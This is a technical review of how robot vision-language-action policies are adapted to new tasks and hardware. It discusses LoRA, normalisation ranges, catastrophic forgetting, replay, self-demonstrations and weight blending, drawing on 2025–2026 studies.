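Which parts were trained mattered much more than whether they were trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning. When Ferchau and colleagues froze the vision-language part and trained only the movement-generating part, the score fell to 0.15. Freezing only the image encoder gave 0.14, while applying LoRA to it gave 0.43. *VLAFlow* (2026) reports a similar pattern on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. LoRA on the vision-language part alone reached 96.2% success, compared with 63.2% to 78.6%, depending on the rank, for LoRA on the movement part alone. The vision-language version trained less than half as many parameters as the largest movement-only version.

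Both results suggest a policy has to change how it interprets images and instructions to work in a new setting. Its old tasks depend on the same interpretation, so training the parts that help most in the new setting may also be the most likely to damage old skills.

Training the image encoder is also risky when examples are scarce. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* kept it frozen because, with only about 150 to 600 samples per task in simulated benchmarks, training it was the main cause of severe regressions in preliminary runs. By contrast, Ferchau and colleagues had 800 demonstrations and a real workspace unlike the one the model had been trained on. Neither approach is clearly right for an engineer with a new camera and 50 recordings.

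Researchers also disagree about the rank. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) argues that robot policies may need a rank near 128, whereas 4 or 8 is often enough for language models. Its method, which varies the rank by layer and input, improved success by up to 31.6% over standard LoRA when one policy learned several tasks on a real arm. Ferchau and colleagues saw no benefit above rank 32. However, they had trained the image encoder in full, which left less for LoRA to do, and they acknowledge that how they set α may have slowed learning at high ranks.

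Ferchau and colleagues tested only the four new tasks. The unadapted π0 had scored zero on their arm, so it had no working skills there to lose. The invented laboratory robot has 20 working skills that it could lose.

### What a new body changes

Robots differ in how many numbers they take from a policy and in what those numbers mean. The UR5e in the assembly tests takes seven, one for each joint and one for the gripper. The two-armed robot in *FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes fourteen. For each arm, six numbers give the *change* in a joint's angle and the seventh gives the gripper's *target position*. If a controller treated all seven as target positions, "turn 0.02 radians further" would become "go to 0.02 radians", which could cause a large swing. Reading degrees as radians would make an angle about 57 times too large.

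Developers who train one model for many robots try to give these numbers a common meaning. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) expresses arm movements relative to the gripper's current position and aligns the gripper's axes across all robots, so that "forward" produces similar values on each of them. All the robots share one long list of outputs, and training ignores the entries for parts a robot lacks. If a later upgrade added one of those parts, the model would have to use entries it had never learned for that robot.

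Timing also affects what a command does. If a policy moves the hand 2 mm per step, the hand travels at 60 mm per second when the controller takes 30 steps a second, and at 120 mm per second when it takes 60. Delay causes a different error. If the hand is moving at 100 mm per second and the arm takes a tenth of a second to respond to an image, the hand is by then 10 mm from where the image showed it.

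A policy trained with several camera positions can still lose accuracy when the camera is in a new one. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that, in real-robot tests from a position missing from the training data, such a policy succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at a task with a headphone stand. Training the policy to give consistent movements across views, as the paper proposes, raised this to 14. With a laptop lid, which is larger and needs less exact alignment, the improved policy succeeded in all 30 attempts. Lowering a tube into a rotor is probably more like the headphone task, which needs more exact alignment.

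Our laboratory robot also has longer fingers. If its fingers pivot at the base, the force at the tips equals the motor's turning force divided by the length of the finger. Fingers that are 50% longer then grip with a third less force for the same motor command, and tubes that used to stay put may slip. The command for "closed" could also leave a different gap between the fingertips. Both problems can occur even if the policy's weights stay the same.

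### How a wrong range rescales every movement

Some joints turn by hundredths of a radian while a gripper opens by several centimetres. To help training, developers convert these quantities to a similar scale, a step called normalisation, and convert the model's outputs back before the robot moves. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) lists three common methods, which use the data's average and spread, its minimum and maximum, or two of its percentiles.

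Hong and colleagues use the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training movements, $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their formula for turning a model output *z* back into a movement *a* is

$$a = q_{01} + \frac{z+1}{2}\,(q_{99}-q_{01})$$

An output of −1 means the bottom of the range and 1 means the top. *VLA Foundry* (2026) explains why percentiles are useful when data contains outliers. If most movements lie within 20 mm but one jerk of 200 mm sets the maximum, scaling by the minimum and maximum could squeeze all ordinary movements into outputs between −0.1 and 0.1.

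Now suppose the policy learned with a range of −20 to 20 mm per step, but somebody loads a file from another robot or dataset. The same three outputs would produce these movements:

| Model output | Correct range: −20 to 20 mm | Wrong range: −40 to 40 mm | Wrong range: −10 to 50 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −10 mm | −20 mm | 5 mm |
| 0 | 0 mm | 0 mm | 20 mm |
| 0.5 | 10 mm | 20 mm | 35 mm |

The range of −40 to 40 mm doubles every movement. The range of −10 to 50 mm multiplies every movement by 1.5 and then adds 20 mm, so the hand moves forward even when the policy commands it to stay still or move back slightly. The software would not report an error, because every value is a valid number and the list has the right length. A safety layer would step in only if a movement exceeded one of its limits.

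In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, Tai (2026) measured the effect by replaying recorded demonstrations in the LIBERO simulator. With the correct range, all 28 recordings in one group of tasks succeeded. Shifting the range partway towards a plausible one from a related dataset cut the number to 17 and then to 7, and replacing it completely left only two. In each of three other groups of tasks, with 23 to 28 recordings per group, at most one recording succeeded under the substitutions Tai reports.

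A working policy might correct some of these errors because it has camera feedback, which a replay lacks, and Tai does not claim that real robots would fail at the same rates. More practically, anyone with both range files can calculate how far the movements will differ before the robot moves.

Ranges can also change during routine fine-tuning, even if nobody chooses the wrong file. If engineers recalculate the range from each new dataset, the same output from the old weights produces a different movement. If they keep the range from the first task, it may be too narrow for later ones. Hong and colleagues compared five ways of setting the range while π0.5 learned sequences of five tasks on real arms. They ran four sequences and scored each task over ten attempts. In all four, the best method used a fixed range calculated from eight recordings of general arm movements made before the first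 task. The recordings came from the same robot that learned the tasks, so a change of arm would still require a new calibration.

### Telling weights from configuration

When a robot behaves differently after an update, the cause may be the weights or the configuration around them. Engineers can often tell which by giving the old and new systems the same recorded images, robot state and instruction, then comparing the model's raw outputs and the final motor commands. Many VLAs start each prediction from random noise, so both runs also need the same noise. If the raw outputs match but the commands differ, the cause is in the configuration that converts outputs into commands, such as the range or units. If the raw outputs differ, the weights or the input processing must have changed.

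An update may change both the weights and the range. Weights should be used with the range they were trained with, so an engineer who restores the old weights also has to restore the old range.

### Fine-tuning as a service

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a trial version of a service that handles most of this work for robot companies. A customer uploads data, starts fine-tuning on the company's computers and runs the resulting model over the internet, according to *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026). After four days of work with the service, one early customer, Almond, had taught a two-armed robot to smooth the rough edges of parts used to build the robot itself. Some customers had trouble with their network connections, which matters because the robot waits for a distant computer to send its next movement.

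Under this arrangement, Physical Intelligence runs the model and the customer controls the cameras, gripper and motor controller, so neither controls every part of the tested system. The company also expects to update the underlying models rapidly. A customer who moved to a newer model would need to test the robot again, even if the training data stayed the same.

Physical Intelligence describes improvement as a cycle in which customers collect demonstrations, train a model, test it and use its failures to decide what to record next. This is a sensible way to improve performance on a new task, but it would not prompt anyone to restore lost performance on an old task that nobody tests, because no failures would be recorded. The announcement gives customer examples without success rates or results for older tasks.

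Guo and colleagues first trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on over 100,000 hours of recordings that people made with handheld grippers, then on about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data. To test how quickly the model could learn, they fine-tuned it on four new tasks at once: packing a phone, refilling a printer, loading laundry and packing a box. They used 36 hours of demonstrations, an average of nine per task. The model succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5 after fine-tuning on the same tasks.

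A news report, ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), lists the result for each task:

| Task | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | 70% | 30% |
| Printer refilling | 70% | 20% |
| Laundry loading | 80% | 40% |
| Box packing | 80% | 70% |

Each figure comes from ten attempts, so the overall comparison is 30 successes in 40 against 16 in 40. If the attempts were independent, the true advantage is probably between 15 and 55 percentage points. Xiaomi ran the comparison itself, and its model had already been trained extensively on the company's own robots, whereas it fine-tuned π0.5 from the general release. With four times as much data, the scores rose to 85% and 53%.

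These figures measure how well each model learned the new tasks. Guo and colleagues also tested versions of their model on household jobs such as tidying a sofa and storing shoes, without fine-tuning it for any of them. The paper does not report repeating those tests after the four-task update, which would have shown whether the model could still do the old jobs.

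## How much do robot models forget after an update?

To find out how learning a new task has affected a robot model's performance on old ones, someone has to retest it on the old ones. Several research groups have done this while fine-tuning a policy on one task after another. Two of these studies, from March and May 2026, seem to contradict each other. One finds that large robot models hardly forget, and the other finds that they forget almost everything.

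### What an update can damage

After learning to use the centrifuge, the hypothetical laboratory robot may no longer be able to pour between beakers. Testing it on pouring again will reveal the loss. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

The robot might instead stop following instructions. Asked to press the button on the heating plate, it could reach for the centrifuge lid, even though it can still press buttons perfectly well. An update can also erode the general visual knowledge that a VLA gets from its pretraining on images and text, such as what a pipette looks like. (Refusing dangerous requests is another ability at risk, and it needs safety tests of its own.)

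A success rate combines these losses into one number. The robot fails the button test whether it has forgotten the movement, misread the request or failed to recognise the plate. It can also pass a test without following the instruction if the bench holds only one object it knows how to handle.

For old tasks, the arithmetic is simple. Let $c_{i,k}$ be the success rate on task *i* after the policy has been trained on tasks 1 to *k*. Then

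$$\text{forgetting} = c_{i,i} - c_{i,k} \qquad\qquad \text{retention} = \frac{c_{i,k}}{c_{i,i}}$$

If a robot pours successfully in 90% of attempts just after learning to pour, and in 45% after learning two more tasks, it has forgotten 45 percentage points and retained half of the skill. Both numbers are useful because a fall from 40% to zero is a smaller loss in percentage points but leaves none of the skill.

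Researchers summarise a whole sequence of tasks in two main ways. Backward transfer (BWT) compares each old task's final score with its score just after training:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\left(c_{i,K} - c_{i,i}\right)$$

where *K* is the number of tasks. A negative value means forgetting. Negative backward transfer (NBT) has the opposite sign and averages the loss over every later test, not just the last one. For task *i* it is

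$$\text{NBT}_i = \frac{1}{K-i}\sum_{k=i+1}^{K}\left(c_{i,i} - c_{i,k}\right)$$

and the overall figure is the average across tasks. The two can differ a lot for the same robot. Suppose that a task starts at 90% and then scores 90%, 60% and zero after each of three further tasks. Its NBT is 40 points, while its contribution to BWT is a loss of 90.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested π0 and GR00T N1.5, each with about three billion parameters, in the LIBERO simulator. They used four groups of ten tasks, such as putting different groceries in a basket. Each model learned the tasks in a group one at a time, with 10,000 training steps per task.

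The team also trained the policies with experience replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training for a new one. They kept 1,000 examples from each old task, or 15% to 20% of that task's data. Each example paired one set of observations with the movement that followed. Half of all training examples came from this stored data.

Under these conditions, GR00T N1.5 lost an average of 2.7 points on old tasks, and π0 improved by 1.6. Three small policies trained from scratch with the same replay lost 12.7 to 24.5 points. The results are averages over several random seeds, but the paper does not give the number of attempts per task.

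Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published the real-robot study, *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, two months later. They taught π0.5 five one-arm tasks, including stacking bowls and folding a towel, and five two-arm tasks, including packing a bag into a box. They recorded 500 demonstrations of each one-arm task and 300 of each two-arm task, and trained all 2.7 billion of the model's parameters.

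Their scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit. A robot that lines up with a button and comes within 3 cm of it, but does not press it, earns two of the three available points. After training on the five one-arm tasks without replay, the average loss on the first four was 81.0 points. Scores for stacking bowls and hanging up a cup, both nearly perfect at first, fell to 20 and zero respectively. On the two-arm tasks, the average loss was 68.6 points.

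Zhu and colleagues used one random seed and do not report how many attempts each score is based on, but chance is still unlikely to explain drops this large. With replay, performance on the old tasks improved slightly instead of falling.

### Replay explains most of the conflict

Liu and colleagues also ran two of their task groups without replay, and these runs are the fair comparison with the May study. The table shows the average number of points lost on old tasks. A negative number means performance improved.

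| Tasks | Model | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object (simulated) | π0 | 69.6 | −0.7 |
| LIBERO-Object (simulated) | GR00T N1.5 | 75.2 | 0.4 |
| LIBERO-10 (simulated) | π0 | 56.2 | −7.0 |
| LIBERO-10 (simulated) | GR00T N1.5 | 75.8 | 8.2 |
| Five one-arm tasks (real) | π0.5 | 81.0 | −1.5 |
| Five two-arm tasks (real) | π0.5 | 68.6 | −1.9 |

In both studies, models forgot severely without replay and little or nothing with it. The resistance to forgetting in the March paper's title applies only to pretrained models that keep practising their old tasks.

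Zhu and colleagues say that their policies forgot more than earlier simulated studies had reported, but the runs without replay give this claim little support. As a share of the average score just after training, the simulated losses are roughly 76% to 89% and the real ones 74% to 82%. The comparison is rough because the March study uses NBT and the May study uses BWT, but it suggests that the choice of measure is not masking a large difference between them.

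Lightweight fine-tuning, whether it freezes part of a model or trains few of its weights, is poor evidence that an update has left old skills intact. The March study froze GR00T N1.5's image and language parts and trained only the part that generates movements. In π0, it used LoRA for the language and movement parts and trained the whole image encoder. Without replay, neither approach preserved performance on the old tasks.

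The amount of replay the models need is less certain. Liu and colleagues report often seeing zero forgetting when they keep only 2% of the old data, but most results in their tables show some forgetting. With 100 stored moments per task, losses ranged from 4 to 53 points across the two models and four task groups, and only π0 on LIBERO-Object came close to zero. With ten moments, losses ranged from 51 to 78 points.

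In the May study, by contrast, a store described as 0.2% of the data kept the average loss to about nine points. Zhu and colleagues store whole demonstrations, so even their smallest store held one complete example of each old task, recorded at 30 images per second. The ten moments in the March study were isolated and picked at random. Because the studies count stored data differently, an engineer can tell little from the percentage alone about how much forgetting a store will prevent.

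### Other possible causes

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons why earlier tests may have made robot models look too robust. One is that the tasks in a simulated benchmark are too alike, since they share one robot body and similar scenes. Results from both studies support this. On LIBERO-10, which has the most varied tasks of the four groups, GR00T N1.5 lost 52.5 points with 100 stored moments per task, compared with 12 to 28 on the other groups. π0 lost 22.9 points on LIBERO-10 and at most 15.5 on the others.

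The real robot showed a similar effect when Zhu and colleagues alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks. Replay settings that had worked for each type separately stopped working, and learning a one-arm task badly damaged the two-arm tasks learned earlier. The team attributes the damage to one-arm training teaching the policy to keep the other arm still. That explanation would also fit GR00T N1, which lost a two-handed handover after fine-tuning on right-handed recordings. With more replay, weighted towards the two-arm tasks, the average loss over the ten-task sequence was 2.7 points.

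Another criticism is that the models may have seen the benchmark during pretraining, so a high score could reflect that earlier exposure rather than skills kept through the updates. Liu and colleagues partly tested this by comparing the usual π0 with a version that started from a model pretrained on images and text but no robot data. With 1,000 stored moments per task, that version lost only 1.6 points on average over three task groups, so prior robot training cannot be the main reason for the good result. It may matter more when fewer moments are stored, since with ten per task the usual π0 kept more of its old skills than the other version.

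The remaining criticism concerns normalisation, the scaling of movements to a common range. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier studies calculated this range from all the tasks, including those the robot had not yet been trained on. Nobody updating a real robot could do that. Using later tasks in this way may have made the simulated sequences easier to learn, but it did not prevent severe forgetting in the runs without replay.

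However, a change of range can look like forgetting. When Zhu and colleagues gave each new task its own range, the change disrupted skills the policy had already learned. Keeping the first task's range worked best, just as a fixed range did in the tests by Hong and colleagues.

It is still unclear whether real data causes more forgetting than simulated data. The two studies used different models, tasks, amounts of data and scoring methods, and trained different parts of the models. Neither ran the same tasks both in simulation and on a robot. The more useful finding for an operator is that, in every setting the studies tested, models fine-tuned only on new tasks forgot most of the old ones.

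### Skills that return quickly

A robot can fail a task while its model's weights still hold much of what it learned. Liu and colleagues tested for this by training π0 on one task, then on a second, and then on the first again with all of the original data. The retraining used the model's image and language parts as they were after the second task. π0 regained its earlier best success rate in 6% to 11% of the original number of training steps, while a small policy trained from scratch needed 33% to 187%.

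The comparison suggests that the pretrained model retained much of what it had learned about the task but could no longer use it. However, the model had been trained on only one other task in between, so the comparison does not show that a skill would return as quickly after ten updates.

The team also tried to locate the loss by combining parts of π0 saved before an update with parts saved after it. The updated image and language parts reduced performance on the old task more than the updated movement part did. This supports the concern, raised by the results of Ferchau and colleagues, that the parts most useful to retrain are also the riskiest for old skills.

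Quick retraining helps an engineer who has noticed the problem and kept the recordings. It does not undo any damage the robot did before then, such as spilling a laboratory sample.

### Did the robot stop following instructions?

Neither study tested instruction following separately. LIBERO-Goal comes closest because its ten tasks share the same few objects, so the robot cannot tell from the scene alone whether, for example, to put the bowl on the stove or on the cabinet.

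With 100 stored moments per task, GR00T N1.5 lost 28 points on LIBERO-Goal but only 12 to 15 on the groups about object types and positions. This would fit with the model having begun to confuse instructions, but π0 does not show the same pattern. It lost about 15 points on both LIBERO-Goal and the group about positions. Counting the ways the robots failed would be more informative, because putting a bowl neatly in the wrong place suggests a misread instruction, while dropping it suggests a lost movement.

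### When a robot model can no longer answer questions

The largest reported loss is in general vision. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language models before and after training them to control robots. One test, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. After training on robot recordings alone, Qwen3-VL's score on POPE fell from 88.87% to 0.04%.

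A score near zero more likely means that the model no longer produces a recognisable yes or no than that it can't use the pictures. Half of the correct answers in POPE are "yes", so a model that ignored the pictures and always answered "yes" would be right about half the time. The model's robot training rewarded only correct movements, so nothing in it maintained the ability to answer in words.

The 0.04% could also be an F1 score. Some researchers report POPE results this way, and the paper does not say which score it uses. A model that answers "no" to every question has an F1 score of zero. Under either explanation, we cannot tell from the 0.04% whether the model can still recognise a cup.

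A second experiment suggests that the models lost more than the answer format. Yu, Lian and colleagues also trained the models on an equal mixture of robot data and questions about pictures. They report that scores on general vision tests still fell steeply, even though these models had kept practising answers. To check whether the models lost the knowledge itself or only the ability to express it, researchers could train a small classifier on a model's internal image features. If the classifier could still detect the cup, the model would have kept that knowledge.

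Losing the format may be harmless for a robot that never answers questions, but it would matter in a system like π0.5, where the same model writes the next subtask in words before the robot moves. Losing the knowledge itself would matter for more robots, because a robot told to fetch a pipette has to recognise one.

*TwinBrainVLA* offers some evidence on this point. It pairs the model being trained with a frozen copy of the original, which the trained model can use at every layer. On four simulated tasks, the pair built from Qwen3-VL succeeded in 64.5% of attempts, compared with 55.2% for a single model trained in the ordinary way.

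Part of that gain could come from having a second model, so the team also trained a pair in which neither copy was frozen. That pair scored 58.8%, 5.7 points lower than the pair with the frozen original. In the same experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL, the difference was 9.4 points. The team reports averages over 480 attempts. If that total covers all four tasks, the 5.7-point difference could still be due to chance, but the 9.4-point difference probably is not.

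Tests on a real arm are less clear. The team recorded 300 demonstrations of the arm putting red, green and blue blocks in a box, then made 30 attempts with each kind of request:

| Request | Ordinary model | With frozen original |
|---|---|---|
| A colour used in training | 22 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| A yellow block | 9 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| All the blocks | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

With the frozen copy, the robot succeeded six more times with yellow blocks and six more times with familiar colours, so it may just have become better at picking up blocks. Yu, Lian and colleagues instead take these results as a sign that keeping general knowledge helps a robot handle new requests. With 30 attempts each, a gap as large as 15 to 9 would arise by chance about one time in five.

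General vision tests are best treated as a warning. A collapse in scores shows that training has changed the model drastically, but not which robot tasks will fail. The ordinary model could still pick up most of the familiar blocks after its scores collapsed.

### A small fall after one update

The losses without replay were large enough to see in a handful of attempts. An update that replays old data is more likely to cause a small loss, which is much harder to detect. *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a real UR5 arm running π0.5.

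Their system searches video for the cause of the robot's failures, rebuilds the scene in simulation and generates corrected demonstrations. It trains the policy on these and the original real recordings, then trains it further in the simulated scenes using reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing the task. The team then returns the robot to work and uses any new failures for the next update.

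The team followed two tasks through two such updates:

| Task | Before | After first update | After second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on coaster | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Fruit in basket | 65% | 100% | 95% |

The average rose from 62.5% to 75% and then to 92.5%, so anyone watching only the average would have missed the fall in the cup task. The paper suggests that a single targeted update can expose or introduce new kinds of failure. That is plausible, but the fall is weak evidence for it.

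The team's standard test is 20 attempts per task. If it applied here, successes on the cup task fell from 12 to 10. Even if the update had no effect and the true success rate was 55% both times, a fall of two or more successes would occur in about 32% of such comparisons. These counts are compatible with any change in the true success rate from a fall of 37 percentage points to a rise of 19.

The later improvement, from 10 successes to 18, is more convincing. If the second update had done nothing, the probability of a difference at least that large in either direction would be about 1.4%. The fall from 100% to 95% in the fruit task reflects a single failed attempt.

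Even a real drop in performance on the cup task might not be forgetting, because the paper does not report which failures the first update was meant to correct. If they came only from the fruit task, the drop would be forgetting. But if they included failures with the cup, the robot may have learned the wrong correction.

Yu, Wang and colleagues also tested what the original recordings contribute. Across four tasks under familiar conditions, the full method succeeded in 93.75% of attempts (75 of 80), compared with 85% (68 of 80) without real data in either stage of training. The team concludes that real data mainly prevents forgetting. The difference is in the expected direction but could also be due to chance. Both versions did much better than the robot did before any update, when it succeeded in 62.5% of attempts.

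The team's protocol tests each method from the same starting positions. If the two updates were also tested that way, comparing the results position by position would give more information than comparing totals. An old version and a new one that both score 50% might fail at the same ten positions or at ten different ones. With totals alone, a test would need nearly 400 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 60% to 50%.

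## Which ways of adapting a robot preserve its old skills?

Replay, which mixes recordings of old tasks into the new training data, is the best-supported way to preserve a robot's old skills. Every stage of training still includes the old tasks, so a change that makes the robot worse at them raises the training error. Replay prevented most or all of the performance loss in both the simulated and the real-robot studies of forgetting.

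However, a robot's owner may not have the recordings. Developers of a pretrained policy such as π0.5 can release its weights without its training data. Our invented laboratory has old recordings, but they all show a gripper that the robot no longer uses.

### Rehearsing the old model's own attempts

One substitute for missing recordings comes from Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*. Before updating a policy, they run it on the robot with instructions for tasks it already knows. They record the images, the robot's state and the movements that the policy chooses. These self-demonstrations then join the expert demonstrations of the new task, and training minimises

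$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

where each term measures the policy's error on one kind of data, and λ sets the weight of the self-demonstrations. The team got its best results by drawing equally from both kinds.

They measured forgetting most precisely in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. π0.5 scored zero there at first, so the team trained it on ten tasks, such as lifting a pot and opening a microwave, using 500 demonstrations. They then fine-tuned the resulting policy on two new tasks, stacking a red block on a green one and the reverse. Each policy made 50 attempts per task:

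| Training data for the update | Ten old tasks | Two new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | 90.8% | not reported |
| New demonstrations only | 16.6% | 93% |
| New demonstrations only, with LoRA | 28.0% | 87% |
| Plus ten self-demonstrations per old task | 70.6% | 98% |
| Plus ten original demonstrations per old task | 81.8% | 100% |
| Plus 20% of the original data, as isolated moments | 85.6% | 97% |

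After ordinary fine-tuning, the policy never succeeded at six of the ten old tasks. Self-demonstrations prevented most of this loss, but every old task still ended below its starting score. Picking up two bottles, for example, fell from 98% to 48%. Ten original demonstrations per task, the fairest comparison, preserved 11 percentage points more than self-demonstrations, so the original recordings are the better choice when an engineer has them.

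The low LoRA score is further evidence that training fewer parameters does not by itself protect old skills. When the team combined LoRA with the isolated moments of original data, the policy kept 84.6% on the old tasks but reached only 77% on the new ones.

### A new camera angle

In a second simulated test, Garg and colleagues moved the head camera 45 cm forward and pointed it straight down. The paper calls this an embodiment gap, which is easy to misread because the arms and grippers stayed the same. The camera change alone cut the success rate on the old tasks from 90.8% to 51.6%, before any update.

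Fine-tuning on the new tasks, filmed from the new angle, lowered performance on the old tasks further, to 21.4%. Adding self-demonstrations recorded from that angle raised it to 36.0%, which was still lower than if the policy had not been updated.

Results for single tasks suggest a reason. From the new angle, the original policy put a cup on a coaster in 24% of attempts. Training only on block stacking raised this to 46%, perhaps because the policy got used to the view from above, but with self-demonstrations the success rate stayed at 24%. Success at lifting a pot rose from 48% to 50% with new demonstrations alone but fell to 32% with self-demonstrations. Success at hitting a block with a hammer fell from 80% to 2% with new demonstrations alone, but only to 60% with self-demonstrations. Self-demonstrations seem to help when the old policy still works from the new angle, but when it mostly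 fails, they train the new policy to copy its failures.

This simulated test does not show what would happen with a different arm or gripper. The team's real robot gives some evidence on that.

### Failed grasps that help, and failed grasps that harm

The real robot was an ALOHA, a research machine with two arms. The released π0.5 reached for the correct cube in 80% of attempts but never grasped one, probably because the grippers and the top camera differed from those in its pretraining data. The team recorded 30 human demonstrations of picking up a red or green cube, which took 2.2 minutes in all, and added 15 self-demonstrations of putting objects and laundry into containers. Each score comes from 20 attempts:

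| Task | Human cube demonstrations only | Plus self-demonstrations | Human demonstrations of every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a red or green cube | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up a new object | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Put an object in a container | 0% | 55% | 65% |
| Put laundry at least partly in a basket | 10% | 40% | 90% |

None of the 15 self-demonstrations contained a successful grasp. The policy apparently learned to grasp from the human demonstrations, while its own failed attempts preserved the movement towards the container. The rise from zero to 11 successes in 20 is far too large to be due to chance. The improvement with cubes, from 13 successes to 18, is less certain because a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

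Garg and colleagues also tested two skills that were in neither set of recordings, pushing objects and pouring or tipping them out. Six people watched 20 scenes of each skill without knowing which policy they were seeing. They judged that the policy with self-demonstrations attempted the requested push in 82% of cases, compared with 38% for the policy trained on human demonstrations of every task. For pouring, the figures were 94% and 43%. Training on human demonstrations therefore seems to have done more damage to unpractised skills, although it produced better results on the practised tasks. The comparison leaves out the original policy, so we can't tell how much either skill declined after the update. The 120 ratings for each skill are also not independent, because they cover only 20 scenes.

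In another experiment, self-demonstrations clearly harmed the robot's ability to pick up ordinary objects. The team trained the robot to fit coloured gears onto pegs, and adding self-demonstrations raised its success from four attempts in ten to nine in ten. When then tested on picking up ordinary objects, the policy trained only on gears succeeded in 85% of 20 scenes, while the one with self-demonstrations succeeded in only 20%. The team suggests this happened because the human demonstrations covered only the larger gears, so all the training on ordinary objects came from failed grasps.

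The method also needs a person to choose the instructions and carefully filter out attempts in which the arm never approaches the right object or jams its gripper against a basket. In one test, poorly filtered self-demonstrations gave worse results than using none. As a shortcut, the team also used the old policy to predict actions for scenes from human recordings, without running the robot, but a policy trained on those predictions never succeeded.

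An engineer therefore has to run the old policy on the new hardware before adapting it, when the policy is least reliable. Failed grasps are tolerable with cubes on a table, but much less so with glass tubes above a centrifuge rotor.

An easier precaution is to record demonstrations of several instructions from the same starting scene. After training on 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube, the policy reached for the correct object in only 45% of the container tasks. With 15 demonstrations for each colour, and both cubes always in view, this rose to 75%. If the scene alone reveals the task, the policy can do well in training without using the instruction. Our laboratory could record demonstrations of "open the centrifuge" and "press the heating-plate button" with the bench arranged the same way.

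### Keeping what the model knew before it controlled a robot

Replay and self-demonstrations mainly protect movements. To protect a VLA's general knowledge, developers often use co-training, which mixes robot data with image captions and questions about images. Like replay, co-training reuses old material, but this material comes from the model's pretraining on images and text.

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, object that co-training is expensive and depends on the right proportion of robot data to other data. Finding that proportion can take many training runs, each followed by tests on a robot. They also found that results vary between co-trained policies. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, MolmoAct scored 57.5 and π0.5 only 10.0. The comparison leaves out the model π0.5 was built on, so it does not show how much knowledge π0.5 lost. As with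 the near-zero scores on POPE, some of the gap may come from the format of the answers.

Hancock and colleagues instead propose making the robot data look more like the model's earlier training data. Many VLAs represent movements with rarely used symbols or add a new network to produce them. Hancock's team wrote the movements as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimetres". They used Google's general model Gemini to divide existing recordings into short subtasks, each with a rough plan and a list of movements. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 12 billion parameters, using only LoRA. Gemma already assigned such text a far higher probability than arbitrary symbols, so in principle a small correction to its weights should be enough.

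After this training, the model scored 64.9 on TextVQA, compared with 68.9 before. OpenVLA, a policy that represents movements with rare symbols, scored zero, although the model it was built on had scored 42.5. A version of the first model that used rare symbols for the digits kept about as much general knowledge, so LoRA was probably the main protection.

The wording mattered more when the robot had to use that knowledge. The team asked it to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who did not appear in the robot data. The version with ordinary text succeeded in 60% of 30 attempts, compared with 30% for the version with rare symbols.

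The method is slow, taking a median of 6.1 seconds to generate each set of movements. It also controlled only the hand's position, so the robot could not turn a cap or tilt a beaker. A separate model had to check whether each subtask was complete. On the simplest familiar tasks OpenVLA did better, probably because it had trained on much more robot data. More importantly for updating robots, Gemma had no robot skills before this training. The experiment shows that a model can keep its general knowledge while learning to move an arm, but it does not test whether a second update would preserve the movements learned in the first.

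### Averaging the old and new weights

An engineer can also fine-tune a copy of the policy and then blend it with the original:

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

θ stands for all the model's weights. A λ of 0 gives the old model and a λ of 1 gives the new one. If the engineer trained only a LoRA correction, blending multiplies that correction by λ.

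Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested blending the parameters of the original and fine-tuned policies in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*. They report that the blended policy kept the original's general abilities and handled variations of the new task better than either model alone. Blending requires no old recordings and adds no computation while the robot is running.

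Blending two models' weights doesn't guarantee that any particular skill will survive, because weights act in combination. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights in succession. It returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1 or both are −1. Averaging those two versions makes both weights 0, so the blended network always returns zero. Fine-tuning usually changes weights much less than this, which helps explain why blending a model with its own fine-tuned copy can work.

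The engineer still has to choose λ by testing the robot on old and new tasks, and the best value for pouring may be too low for the centrifuge. Both versions must also use the same normalisation range, because otherwise no single range would suit the blend.

### A separate adapter for each device

An engineer can avoid the compromise by freezing the base model and training a new adapter for each device or task. When the robot needs an old skill, a router selects the adapter for that skill, and the policy runs with exactly the weights it had before. Kadekodi and colleagues trained separate adapters for software tools, which also outperformed a single shared adapter.

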